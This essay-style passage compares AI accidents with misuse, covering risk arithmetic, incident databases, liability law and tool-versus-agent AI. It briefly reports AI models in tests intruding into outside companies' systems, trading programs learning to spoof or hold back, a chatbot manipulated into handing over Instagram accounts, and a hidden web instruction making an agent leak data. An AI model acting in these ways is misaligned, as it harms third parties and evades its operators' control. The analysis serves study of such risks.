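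Suppose a ship has two position sensors, and each gives a wrong reading in one hour out of 1,000. If the faults are independent, both sensors are wrong in the same hour with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in 1,000,000.

Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's faults have a cause that affects both, such as a power cut. The probability becomes:

(0.05 × 0.001) + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

This is about 1 in 20,000, and nearly all of it comes from the shared causes.

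Finally, suppose that someone tries to deceive the sensors with probability 0.01 in any given hour, and that an attempt fools both with probability 0.5. The probability that both are fooled in a given hour is then 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 200.

| Assumption | Probability that both are wrong in a given hour | Average interval in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | 1 in 1,000,000 | 114 years |
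| 5% of faults have a shared cause | About 1 in 20,000 | 2.3 years |
| An attacker targets both | 1 in 200 | 8 days |

These figures are invented, and an attempt every 100 hours would be unusual outside a conflict zone. But attacks would still be a bigger danger than shared faults if attempts came more often than once every 10,000 hours (about 14 months).

Adding a third sensor of the same type cuts the probability of three independent faults to 1 in a billion, but it doesn't protect against a power cut or false signal that affects all three.

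In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one event quickly leads to the next and people have little time to step in. The stock market of May 2010 fits this description well. Perrow also warned that extra safety devices can add complexity and so create new ways for a system to fail. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control replied that good organizations can run such systems with very few accidents.

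The engineer Nancy Leveson developed a method that depends less on listing faults. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts map who or what controls a process, which commands they can give, what feedback they receive and what they believe about the process. For each command, they ask what would happen if the controller:

- didn't give it when it was needed
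- gave it when it was unsafe
- gave it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stopped it too soon or continued it for too long.

The *Royal Majesty* shows why this can help. A fault tree that listed only broken parts would include the loose antenna cable but might leave out the autopilot and the GPS receiver, because both worked as their makers intended. An analyst using Leveson's method would ask how the autopilot could fail to correct the ship's course. It could be using a wrong position, so the analyst would check where its position came from and how it would detect that the position was unreliable. Those checks could have revealed that the autopilot ignored the "invalid" mark sent by the receiver.

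### How an opponent changes the analysis

Someone analysing misuse has to start by asking who might attack, what they want and what they can do. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this threat modelling. They then test whether a model has the abilities an attacker would need. If it does, the company adds safeguards, and a "red team" of testers tries to get past them.

A real attacker may work much harder than the testers, so Shah and colleagues suggest giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of them. They also recommend keeping the red team separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that both groups don't overlook the same weakness. Engineers who test a sensor for faults don't need to compensate for limited effort in this way, because wear and corrosion don't depend on how hard the engineers looked.

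Attackers also respond to defences. Suppose the ship's owner replaces one of the two sensors with a type that uses no satellite signals, and the attacker's chance of fooling both falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If the attacker tries as often as before, the probability falls to 1 in 1,000 per hour, but if the attacker tries five times as often, it goes back to 1 in 200. The attacker might instead give up, choose another ship or tamper with the electronic chart. The owner can't predict the attacker's response from the sensors' specifications.

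For the same reason, past records are less useful for predicting misuse than for predicting accidents. If a sensor has had one fault per 1,000 hours for years, it will probably have about the same rate next month. A power company that has never had an intruder can't make the same prediction, because a war could give someone a motive overnight. Before the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, the power companies' records would have looked normal even while the attackers were studying their targets.

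Attackers can also cause combinations of events that engineers have dismissed as too unlikely. If three independent faults each have a probability of 1 in 1,000, a fault tree gives a probability of 1 in a billion that all three happen at once. Someone with access to the controls might cause all three with a few commands.

Leveson's method needs less adjustment than a fault tree, because the analyst starts with unsafe commands and then looks for what could lead to them. A wrong position is dangerous whether it comes from a loose cable or a false signal. Leveson and William Young later adapted the method to cover security as well as safety.

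### Which remedies work for both

Shah and colleagues argue that the defences developers need against opponents should also prevent harm from mistakes. This makes sense for defences that limit what a system can do. If a grid controller can't overload a line, whatever instructions it receives, it doesn't matter whether a dangerous instruction comes from a hacker or a confused engineer.

Many security measures, however, limit who can use a system. Passwords would not have stopped Knight Capital's router, because the orders came from Knight's own server. Authenticated satellite signals would help against spoofing but would not have helped the *Royal Majesty*, whose GPS antenna cable had come loose.

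| Remedy | Against accidents | Against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| A second sensor of the same type | Helps, unless a fault affects both | Helps little if one false signal fools both |
| A sensor that works on a different principle | Helps | Helps, until attackers find another weakness |
| Passwords and authenticated signals | Help little | Help |
| Testing before release | Helps | Helps if the testers also look for attacks |
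| Tracing and punishing attackers | Does not help | Helps if attackers fear being caught |
| Fixed limits on what a system can do | Help | Help, if attackers can't change the limits |
| Practised manual operation | Helps if people have enough time | Helps if people have enough time |

A limit on the total value of Knight's orders would have stopped both the faulty router and an intruder who took control of it. Shah and colleagues describe a similar remedy, a "shield" that checks an AI system's actions before they take effect, which engineers used with a system that cooled data centres. To prevent mistakes, Shah and colleagues also suggest making systems more capable, keeping them out of situations where one error could be catastrophic, and deploying them in stages, as companies have done with self-driving cars. More capable systems may make fewer mistakes, but they are also more useful to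 someone who wants to misuse them.

Safety and security can also conflict. In a fire, a door should unlock so that people can get out, but a burglar might set off the fire alarm to get in. Protective relays on a power grid create the same problem, because an attacker who could feed a relay false voltage readings could make it disconnect a healthy power station. Publishing the details of an accident helps other companies avoid it, but publishing those of a security flaw before anyone has fixed it also helps attackers.

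### What the incident counts measure

The MIT AI Risk Initiative also tracks reported AI incidents and classifies them with a language model. About half are tagged "intentional". The most common purpose of the systems involved is deepfake video generation. The largest risk category is "malicious actors", followed by system failures and limitations. The great majority of incidents in the "malicious actors" category involve fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

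The tracker's figure of about half can't be taken as the share of all AI harm that is deliberate, because the tracker uses reports that people choose to submit to the AI Incident Database, a public collection. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, points out that the database depends on journalism and so over-represents incidents that attract attention. A deepfake of a celebrity is more likely to make the news than a faulty program that a company quietly fixes. Some harms, such as the effect of AI on how students learn, seldom appear as separate incidents.

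Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) show in *Whose Risks Count?* how much the result depends on which incidents researchers include. They combined three public databases and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. To find out whether companies had warned investors about the risks, they selected incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and had suitable filings before and after the incident. This left 1,901 incidents.

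| Category | Share of all 9,001 incidents | Share of the 1,901 matched incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 43% | 8% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 13% | 30% |

Malicious use is more than three times as common as safety failures in the full set but only about a quarter as common in the matched set, mainly because scammers and deepfake makers don't file reports with financial regulators. Of the 3,828 incidents of malicious use, 1,706 have no organization named as the provider or deployer of the AI system.

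Allmendinger and colleagues also classify 796 of the matched incidents, or 42%, as "system failures", a group that combines unreliable systems, false information and attacks on AI systems. This group includes incidents in which someone tricks a chatbot into breaking its rules. Those incidents are left out of the 3,828 because the coding rules reserve the malicious category for people who use AI to do harm and put attacks on AI elsewhere. So neither figure measures accidents or misuse as defined here.

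Under their coding rules, the coder also decides whether each incident's harm came from using the system for its intended purpose or from misuse, and whether any misuse was by the deployer, a user or an outsider. Counts based on these decisions would be more useful for comparing accidents with misuse than counts based on the type of risk.

The coding seems reliable. A language model did most of it and agreed closely with a human on a sample of 100 incidents. The contents of the databases are a bigger problem. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the matched incidents. Each event or continuing episode counts once, however many people it affects, so a scam with one victim and a blackout with 50 million would count equally. The instructions for screening news reports also exclude ordinary malware and generic computer failures, so a failure like Knight Capital's would probably not be included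 today.

The databases are better evidence that certain kinds of harm happen than of how common they are. Hoffmann reviewed more than 200 incidents, then checked the resulting categories against another 200 chosen at random. Many of the incidents involved single-purpose systems, and the risk of harm was only weakly related to the model's capability. The sample depended on what journalists chose to cover, but it is enough to show that narrow systems cause harm both by accident and through misuse.

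### When attackers hijack an AI tool

In April 2026, hackers started using Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, the hackers used ordinary text messages to get the chatbot to link existing accounts to new email addresses, which let them reset the passwords. The victims included ordinary users, the retailer Sephora and the former Obama White House account. The hackers filled some accounts with pro-Iranian messages and offered others for sale.

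This was misuse, even though Meta had installed the chatbot for legitimate reasons, because people manipulated it to take accounts that weren't theirs. It would also be misuse if thieves took control of a company's AI tool and used it to rob that company. This matches Hoffmann's scheme, which lists attacks on AI systems as a form of intentional harm.

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, would classify both cases differently. They call harm unintentional if the operator of an AI agent did not want it, even if an outsider did. In one of their examples, an agent browsing the web reads a hidden instruction on a page and starts sending out private data, which counts as unintentional because the operator is innocent. This classification suits their goal of tracing a harmful agent to the account that runs it, since a criminal operator will probably try to avoid being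 traced and an innocent one won't. But a government that used the same categories to count attacks would miss every attack that hijacked an innocent operator's agent.

Allmendinger and colleagues count the Instagram case as a system failure, and the chatbot did fail, since Meta had not built it to give accounts to strangers. But the hackers caused the failure on purpose, so a single label leaves out part of what happened. Some of the best remedies don't depend on which label is chosen. If the chatbot had been unable to change an email address without confirmation from the old one, the hackers' messages would not have worked. The same rule would protect a customer if the chatbot tried to change their address by mistake.

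### Foreseeable misuse

Suppliers can often predict that others will misuse their systems. In 2023, users of the forum 4chan used ElevenLabs' voice-cloning model to make hateful recordings in celebrities' voices. Hoffmann classifies this as misuse, since the users wanted to do harm and the developer did not. Apps that turn photographs of real people into sexual images without their consent fall into a different category, "harm by design", because Hoffmann thinks the developer shares the users' intentions.

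Outsiders often can't tell these categories apart, because they don't know what a developer wanted or which model an app uses. It can help to ask whether a product would still have a market if nobody could use it to do harm. A voice-cloning company could still sell to audiobook publishers, but an app that only creates sexual images of people without their consent would have no customers.

Many companies fall between these two. They foresee some misuse, don't want it and do little to prevent it. The resulting harm is still misuse, because the users intend it, but the company may also be negligent or reckless. The EU's AI Act calls such cases "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Allmendinger and colleagues told their coders not to judge whether misuse was foreseeable, because that is a legal question.

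Narrow systems can also be misused in foreseeable ways. In another of Hoffmann's examples, antisemitic groups labelled pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller". Google's image search matched search terms to the words next to pictures, so people who searched for that phrase saw the ovens first. The search program worked as its designers intended, but people had manipulated search rankings for years, so Google had reason to expect similar attempts.

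### Negligent release and the word "accident"

By the definition used here, an injury is an accident if nobody intended it. This includes an injury caused by a program that a company released without testing, as well as one caused by a fault that years of careful testing failed to find. Hoffmann accepts that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and recklessness between the two ends. But investigators rarely have access to a company's internal decisions, so Hoffmann classifies borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise, which puts careless companies in the same category as careful ones that were unlucky.

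The AI researcher David Krueger thinks that dividing the risk of human extinction from AI into "accident" and "misuse" does real damage. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) objects that calling a disaster an accident absolves the people who built and released the technology. It makes the disaster sound unpredictable, when they may have ignored an obvious danger. Krueger also objects to "misuse" because it suggests a villain who wanted the disaster. He expects instead that people who don't want to destroy the world will accept some risk of doing so in return for a large personal benefit.

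Several researchers replied that "accident" doesn't have this meaning. John Wentworth associates the word with industrial accidents, where the danger was often obvious and nobody dealt with it. Steven Byrnes gave the example of a driver who shuts their eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and accidentally drives through the front door of an IKEA. Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To Shah, "structural" is the word that sounds like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organization did anything wrong.

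Krueger called this a good point but was not persuaded. In Krueger's experience, people who use the word "accident" often go on to argue as if nobody could have foreseen the harm. Krueger also argued that a known side effect is not an accident, and suggested "unintentional" as a better word in most cases. Krueger mainly objected to treating accident and misuse as the only two possibilities, and Byrnes agreed. If two countries each used AI to try to win a war and killed everyone, neither word would describe what happened very well.

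The replies are right about ordinary English, since people say "an accident caused by negligence" without contradicting themselves. Krueger's claim about how people argue is harder to assess, because it rests on personal experience and nobody in the discussion offered systematic evidence. But a report on an accident can easily avoid the danger by also saying what the people responsible knew and what precautions they took. Uber's crash in Tempe was an accident, and the NTSB still criticized the company's risk assessment and its supervision of operators.

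Krueger also worries that talk of accidents makes people think developers only need to be more careful, when competition pushes them to be less careful. People can also make the opposite mistake, by letting a company blame competition for its own choice to skip a test. Investigators can avoid both mistakes by asking what the company's rivals did. If they all skipped the test, punishing one company may change little unless the others expect the same treatment. If most rivals ran it, it was possible to resist the pressure.

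## Who answers for harm that no machine intended

A company that skips a safety test may have to answer for it in court, where the outcome often depends on what its staff wanted, knew or should have known. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for US criminal law, grades wrongs by four states of mind: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Some laws also impose "strict" liability, which requires none of them. Suppose a company's delivery robot hits a pedestrian:

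| State of mind | What the manager did |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Sent the robot out to injure the pedestrian |
| Knowledge | Didn't want an injury, but was practically certain that the robot would hit someone |
| Recklessness | Knew that the brakes often failed and sent it out anyway |
| Negligence | Didn't check the brakes, as a careful manager would have |
| None (strict liability) | Checked everything, but the brakes failed |

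The robot may behave identically in every row, with only the manager's state of mind and precautions differing. A law that requires purpose or knowledge is harder to apply when a program does the forbidden thing without anyone having decided on it. If courts looked for the required state of mind in the program, they would find none, and people could avoid such laws by automating.

When a program causes harm without intending it, courts and lawmakers can assign responsibility in three main ways. They can look for the required state of mind in a person behind the program, judge people's conduct by what a reasonable person would have done, or impose liability without fault.

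### The person behind the program

The US ban on spoofing, the crime to which Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty, depends on a person's intention. Congress passed it in July 2010, about two months after the flash crash. Traders often cancel orders because prices change, so cancelling is legal unless the trader planned to cancel when placing the order. The CFTC, which enforces the ban, has said that recklessness is not enough to violate it.

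When a program places trading orders, prosecutors can ask why someone had it built that way. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Michael Coscia, whose programs posted large orders and quickly cancelled them. The programmer had testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act as decoys.

This approach works less well if the program learns. Suppose a firm trains a trading program by rewarding it only for profit, and the program learns that posting and cancelling large orders moves prices in its favour. The program may intend, in a functional sense, to cancel the orders, but nobody at the firm does. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if someone at the firm noticed the pattern and left the program running.

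In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal examined in detail whose knowledge counts when programs make a contract. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it, using a program that took prices from other exchanges. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update them in the program, which could then no longer get outside prices. Quoine normally did about 98% of the trading that kept the exchange supplied with offers.

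Another company, B2C2, also used a program to trade there. The program based its prices on other offers on the exchange. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, so that the program would keep working when there were too few offers. Six days after the password change, the exchange's software automatically bought ether for two customers who had traded with borrowed funds. It paid about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

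Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the customers had made a mistake and B2C2 had known about it. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The court therefore looked at what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the contracts were made. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that the offer "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake", and whether he was trying to take advantage of this.

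The majority decided that he had not, so Quoine had broken its contract. Quoine had pointed to an email that B2C2's programmer sent the morning after the trades, whose subject line began "Major Quoine database breakdown". According to Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal allows Claims against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020), the court held that the email showed only what he thought once he knew about the trades, which was too late to count. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have made of such prices.

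The court's test also covers someone who writes an innocent program, later learns that it is exploiting a mistake and lets it keep running. But the court limited its reasoning to "deterministic" programs, which it described both as programs that always give the same output for the same input and as programs that do only what their programmers told them to do. Learned systems can fit the first description without fitting the second. The office heating controller described earlier, whose engineers froze its settings after training, may always respond to the same temperatures in the same way, but no programmer chose those responses. A court that examined what the engineers knew might find that the engineers had never considered those responses.

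### Reasonable care

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose that the law rely less on anyone's actual state of mind. They compare an AI program to an employee or other agent acting for someone else, except that the program has no intentions. In their view, people should not be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human with a program. A firm that uses a program to manage clients' savings would owe those clients the same high standard of care as a human adviser would.

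Ayres and Balkin recommend two methods that the law already uses. One is to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and the other is to require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use it. The presumption is less attractive because it treats foreseen side effects as intended. That might do little harm in a dispute over compensation, but it would be a poor basis for a criminal conviction.

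Ayres and Balkin explain reasonable care mainly through the example of a chatbot that invents crimes and attributes them to a real person. In the United States, public figures who sue for defamation have to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A plaintiff can't show this about a chatbot, so Ayres and Balkin would treat it as a product whose design may be defective. A court would ask whether its designers chose the training data carefully, tested the model, filtered harmful answers and warned users. The designers would also have to prepare for foreseeable misuse, and users would have to check what they published.

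This would make a company liable for some chatbot statements for which a human speaker would not be liable. Ayres and Balkin defend the difference on the grounds that US law protects careless speakers so that fear of lawsuits doesn't silence them, and a program has no such fear. But the company behind it does, and if it faced many lawsuits it might stop its chatbot from discussing public figures at all, so users would lose accurate answers too. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law doesn't protect a malicious speaker just because listeners want to hear the speech. That is a good argument about deliberate lies, but the existing rule mainly protects people who make honest mistakes.

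Reasonable care is easier to defend in finance, where free speech is rarely at stake. The SEC's case against Knight Capital, for instance, concerned missing safeguards, and the SEC did not have to show that Knight wanted to flood the market with orders. Ayres and Balkin also mention a bill that two US senators introduced in 2023, which Congress did not pass. It would have made firms liable for their AI systems' breaches of securities law, regardless of intent, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. A firm whose program learned to spoof would have had to show, for example, that it had checked for suspicious patterns of cancelled orders.

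In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) keep more of the traditional concept of intention. They list factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the system a legal person. They base their approach on experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed their own strategies. It might help with a trading program that learned to spoof, but it would add little in a case about a grid alarm program.

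### Liability without fault

A company can take reasonable care and still injure someone. Under a negligence rule, the injured person then bears the cost. Strict liability shifts that cost to the company, which can spread it across its customers through prices or insurance.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) takes this approach. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but leaves out free and open-source software that people develop outside a business. Injured people have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive entered into force in December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It applies only to products placed on the market from that date, so no court has decided a case under it yet. A 1985 directive still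 governs older products.

Several provisions deal with problems that software creates:

- **Learning:** courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and this causes harm.
- **Updates:** manufacturers can be liable for defects that arise after the sale if these come from software updates, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, within their control.
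- **Attacks:** a manufacturer's liability to a victim doesn't shrink because someone else, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage.
- **Evidence:** courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect that is likely but extremely difficult to prove because the technology is complex.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use for work at all. It would not have covered investors' losses in the flash crash or a shipping company's losses from a grounding. Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states can remove this defence in some circumstances.

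The European Commission had also proposed a directive to make negligence claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. EU victims whose losses fall outside the new rules will therefore depend mainly on national law.

In the United States, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the draft has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. It was not law in early December 2026. Such a rule would suit incidents like Anthropic's test failures, in which models entered the systems of outside companies that had no contract with the developer. Those companies would not have to show that anyone at Anthropic wanted the intrusions.

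### The Tesla verdict

A 2025 verdict against Tesla in Florida combined strict liability with a judgment about the company's state of mind. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S along a two-lane road in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers within a lane and keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. It uses machine learning to recognize objects, but much of the case concerned what Tesla's staff decided about where drivers could use it and how it kept them attentive.

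McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road and took the car to 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV. The SUV struck two people standing next to it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) set out the evidence before the trial. The car detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it gave no warning of them and did not brake. About a minute earlier, it had displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it. In three months, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" from the system for not paying attention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park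 and back into drive, and resuming Autopilot.

Tesla's manual said Autopilot's steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it on roads like this one. In its report on a fatal 2016 crash, the NTSB had recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. McGee told the court that he knew he was responsible for driving safely but had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

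The plaintiffs argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored the driver with a camera and braked for hazards outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. The judge let these strict-liability claims go to trial and dismissed two others. In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025).

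| | Benavides' estate | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation before dividing fault | $59 million | $70 million | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% share | $19.5 million | $23.1 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | Shared | Shared | $200 million |
| Total against Tesla | | | About $243 million |

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

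Nobody had to decide what the car intended, and the strict-liability claims didn't require proof that Tesla had been careless. But the punitive damages, more than 80% of the award, depended on fault. Florida law allows them only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In car cases, this means "a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter". The judge let the jury consider them because there was evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have restricted where Autopilot worked. Earlier that year, a Florida appeals court had rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, but the federal judge distinguished it because its record contained less evidence of what Tesla knew and could have changed.

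In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) called McGee the sole cause of the crash and argued that no car in 2019 could have prevented it. This is a reasonable objection to the claim about automatic braking, but it is less persuasive against the claim about restricting where Autopilot worked, because that didn't require the car to detect the SUV. Such a restriction might not have prevented the crash either, since McGee could still have sped and looked for his phone. One of the plaintiffs' experts, Mary Cummings, accepted that she couldn't know whether he would have used his phone without Autopilot. The jury's decision to assign him most of the fault fits this evidence better than treating either McGee or Tesla as the only cause.

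The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal reported. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Business groups argued in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that companies will leave out new safety features if including one makes them liable for not including more. They also warned that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may brake needlessly and cause a collision behind it. But the verdict also gives companies a reason to prevent drivers from relying too heavily on the features they sell.

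The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also supported Tesla, asking the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. Tesla had argued for a limit equal to its share, which would bring the total to about $85 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

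### The responsibility gap

The jury could divide fault between two parties because both had made choices that it could judge. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that this becomes impossible for some learning machines. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and could foresee how it would behave.
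2. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its behaviour in response to experience, in ways that its makers and users did not choose.
3. Its makers and users therefore lack the necessary control and foresight for some of what it does.
4. So it is unfair to hold them responsible for those actions.
5. The machine can't be responsible either.
6. So nobody is responsible for them.

Few people reject the fifth premise for current machines. Even Floridi and Sanders, who count some programs as moral agents, don't hold those programs responsible. The second premise limits the argument to systems that learn, so the argument doesn't apply to the blackouts, the *Royal Majesty* or Knight Capital, where people wrote the rules but did not foresee all the results.

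The most direct reply is that an owner can be responsible for harm without controlling the specific action that caused it. Suppose the heating controller kept learning after installation and one night tried switching off the heating, so the pipes froze and burst. Nobody chose that action, but the building's owner chose to install a system that experiments, and could have set a minimum temperature or tested the system first. Similarly, if someone lets an untrained dog off its lead near a playground, people hold the owner responsible for a bite even though the owner has little control over whom the dog bites.

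This reply holds people responsible for the risk they took, but they may not be to blame for the harm that followed. If the owner had tested the controller thoroughly and set a sensible minimum, and an unforeseeable fault had still caused the harm, it might be right to blame nobody. The same could be true of a boiler that explodes after people have taken every reasonable precaution, so the problem isn't specific to learning machines. The gap is more worrying if companies can call harm unforeseeable just because they don't understand the systems they sell.

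How much foresight the first premise requires is also open to question. The owner couldn't predict which night the heating would go off, but could easily predict that an experimenting controller might let the building get too cold. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, argues that developers shouldn't escape responsibility just because the exact route to an injury was new or obscure. The Singapore Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in *Quoine*, saying that programmers "are not expected to be prophets" and asking whether they had anticipated the type of mistake, not its details.

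Strict liability avoids the problem of foresight by dropping the first premise where compensation is concerned. A manufacturer can owe money for a defect without having done anything wrong. But in practice foresight often still matters. Florida's tests for a defective design refer to foreseeable uses or risks, and the EU directive's defence for undiscoverable defects could protect some manufacturers in the kind of case Matthias describes. Strict liability also settles only who pays. The philosopher John Danaher has argued that people harmed by robots may still want to see someone punished, even when nobody deserves it.

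A rule is of little use if nobody can find the person it applies to. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that the law has long treated some nonhuman things, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, as persons. This has worked because human officeholders acted for them, and courts could question, prosecute or replace those people. Some AI agents have no identifiable human in that role, and making the agent a legal person would not provide one, so Rajagopalan argues for focusing on enforcement.

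### When a wrongdoer blames the machine

Investigators may also find the right person, who then claims that the program malfunctioned. Under a strict-liability rule, the victims may receive the same compensation whether or not the claim is true. But a wrongdoer whose excuse succeeds avoids punishment, and much of the deterrence comes from the threat of punishment. Suppose a trader makes $1 million from fake orders and has a 30% chance of being caught. If a trader who is caught can blame a glitch and only has to repay the money, the expected profit is $700,000. If a court can also impose a $3 million fine for deliberate spoofing, the trader can expect to lose $200,000.

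A false story about a malfunction also sends engineers looking for a fault that doesn't exist, while the trader can do the same thing again. The program's supplier may have to pay for a defect its product never had, and its staff may take the blame.

The instructions in ordinary software can reveal a trader's intent, as they did when Coscia's programmer described the decoys. A learned program may contain no such instruction. A trader could train a hundred programs, keep the one that made the most money and avoid asking how it did so. US courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but they need evidence that the person suspected the truth and took steps to avoid confirming it. That evidence could come from staff messages or from records of which programs the firm rejected and what it did after the first complaint.

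The company under investigation often holds these records. Nobody in the Florida case claimed that Tesla wanted the crash, but the parties fought over the car's data. Tesla denied withholding or destroying evidence in bad faith. Electrek reports that the judge later sanctioned the company for violations she called "willful" and "deliberate". An outside researcher had retrieved crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. The EU directive's presumption of a defect gives companies a reason to hand over such data, but it doesn't establish what anyone intended. A company might prefer to accept the presumption and pay for a defect if the missing records would show that someone had caused the harm on purpose.

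## Does keeping AI tool-like make it safe?

Courts usually act after someone has suffered harm. Some researchers hope to prevent the worst harm in advance by building only AI that works as a tool. Their argument can be put simply:

1. The worst dangers from advanced AI come from systems that pursue goals of their own.
2. A tool pursues no goals of its own.
3. So if people build only tools, they avoid those dangers.

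The conclusion covers only the worst dangers, and it assumes that AI systems remain tool-like once people start using them. Keeping AI tool-like would also have done little to prevent most of the incidents described so far, because the systems involved were already tools.

| Incident | Would building the system as a tool have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 attacks an outside organization during a test | Probably, if a person had checked each action and recognized that the target was real |
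| Simulated trading programs learn to hold back | Not necessarily, since traders could follow the same advice by hand |
| FirstEnergy's alarm program stops | No, it was already a tool |
| Intruders open switches at Ukrainian power companies | No, the switches were already tools |
| The *Royal Majesty*'s officers trust a wrong position | No, the GPS receiver and autopilot were already tools |

### Tool AI and AI services

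In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His main example, reposted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a user who doesn't like that route can ask for another. The program gains nothing if the user takes its advice, so it has no reason to trick anyone.

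*Tools versus agents* quotes Karnofsky's definitions of tool and agent AI. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity. A tool then summarizes the result for a person, while an agent carries out the action. Suppose someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering, and it finds that it could either kill everyone or cure all diseases. An agent might carry out the first plan, but a person reading a tool's summary could reject it.

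This safeguard depends on how well the summary describes the plan. The researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that a summary might leave out a plan's main disadvantage or describe the plan in the most attractive way. For example, a plan that "permanently ends all disease" sounds good if the summary omits that it works by killing the patients.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned whether advanced AI has to resemble a single mind. Researchers had usually imagined it as a rational agent pursuing a goal, an idea that began as an idealized model of human decision-makers. Drexler suggested that many AI services, each doing a limited task, could together provide general intelligence. One service might design a bridge and another might check the design, with neither having the goal of getting the bridge built. But the incidents in power grids and financial markets show that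 limited systems can fail together even when each does its own job.

The most developed proposal is "Scientist AI", which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* introduced in 2025. Scientist AI would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, led the work and founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build it. LawZero describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", or the means to act, and wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

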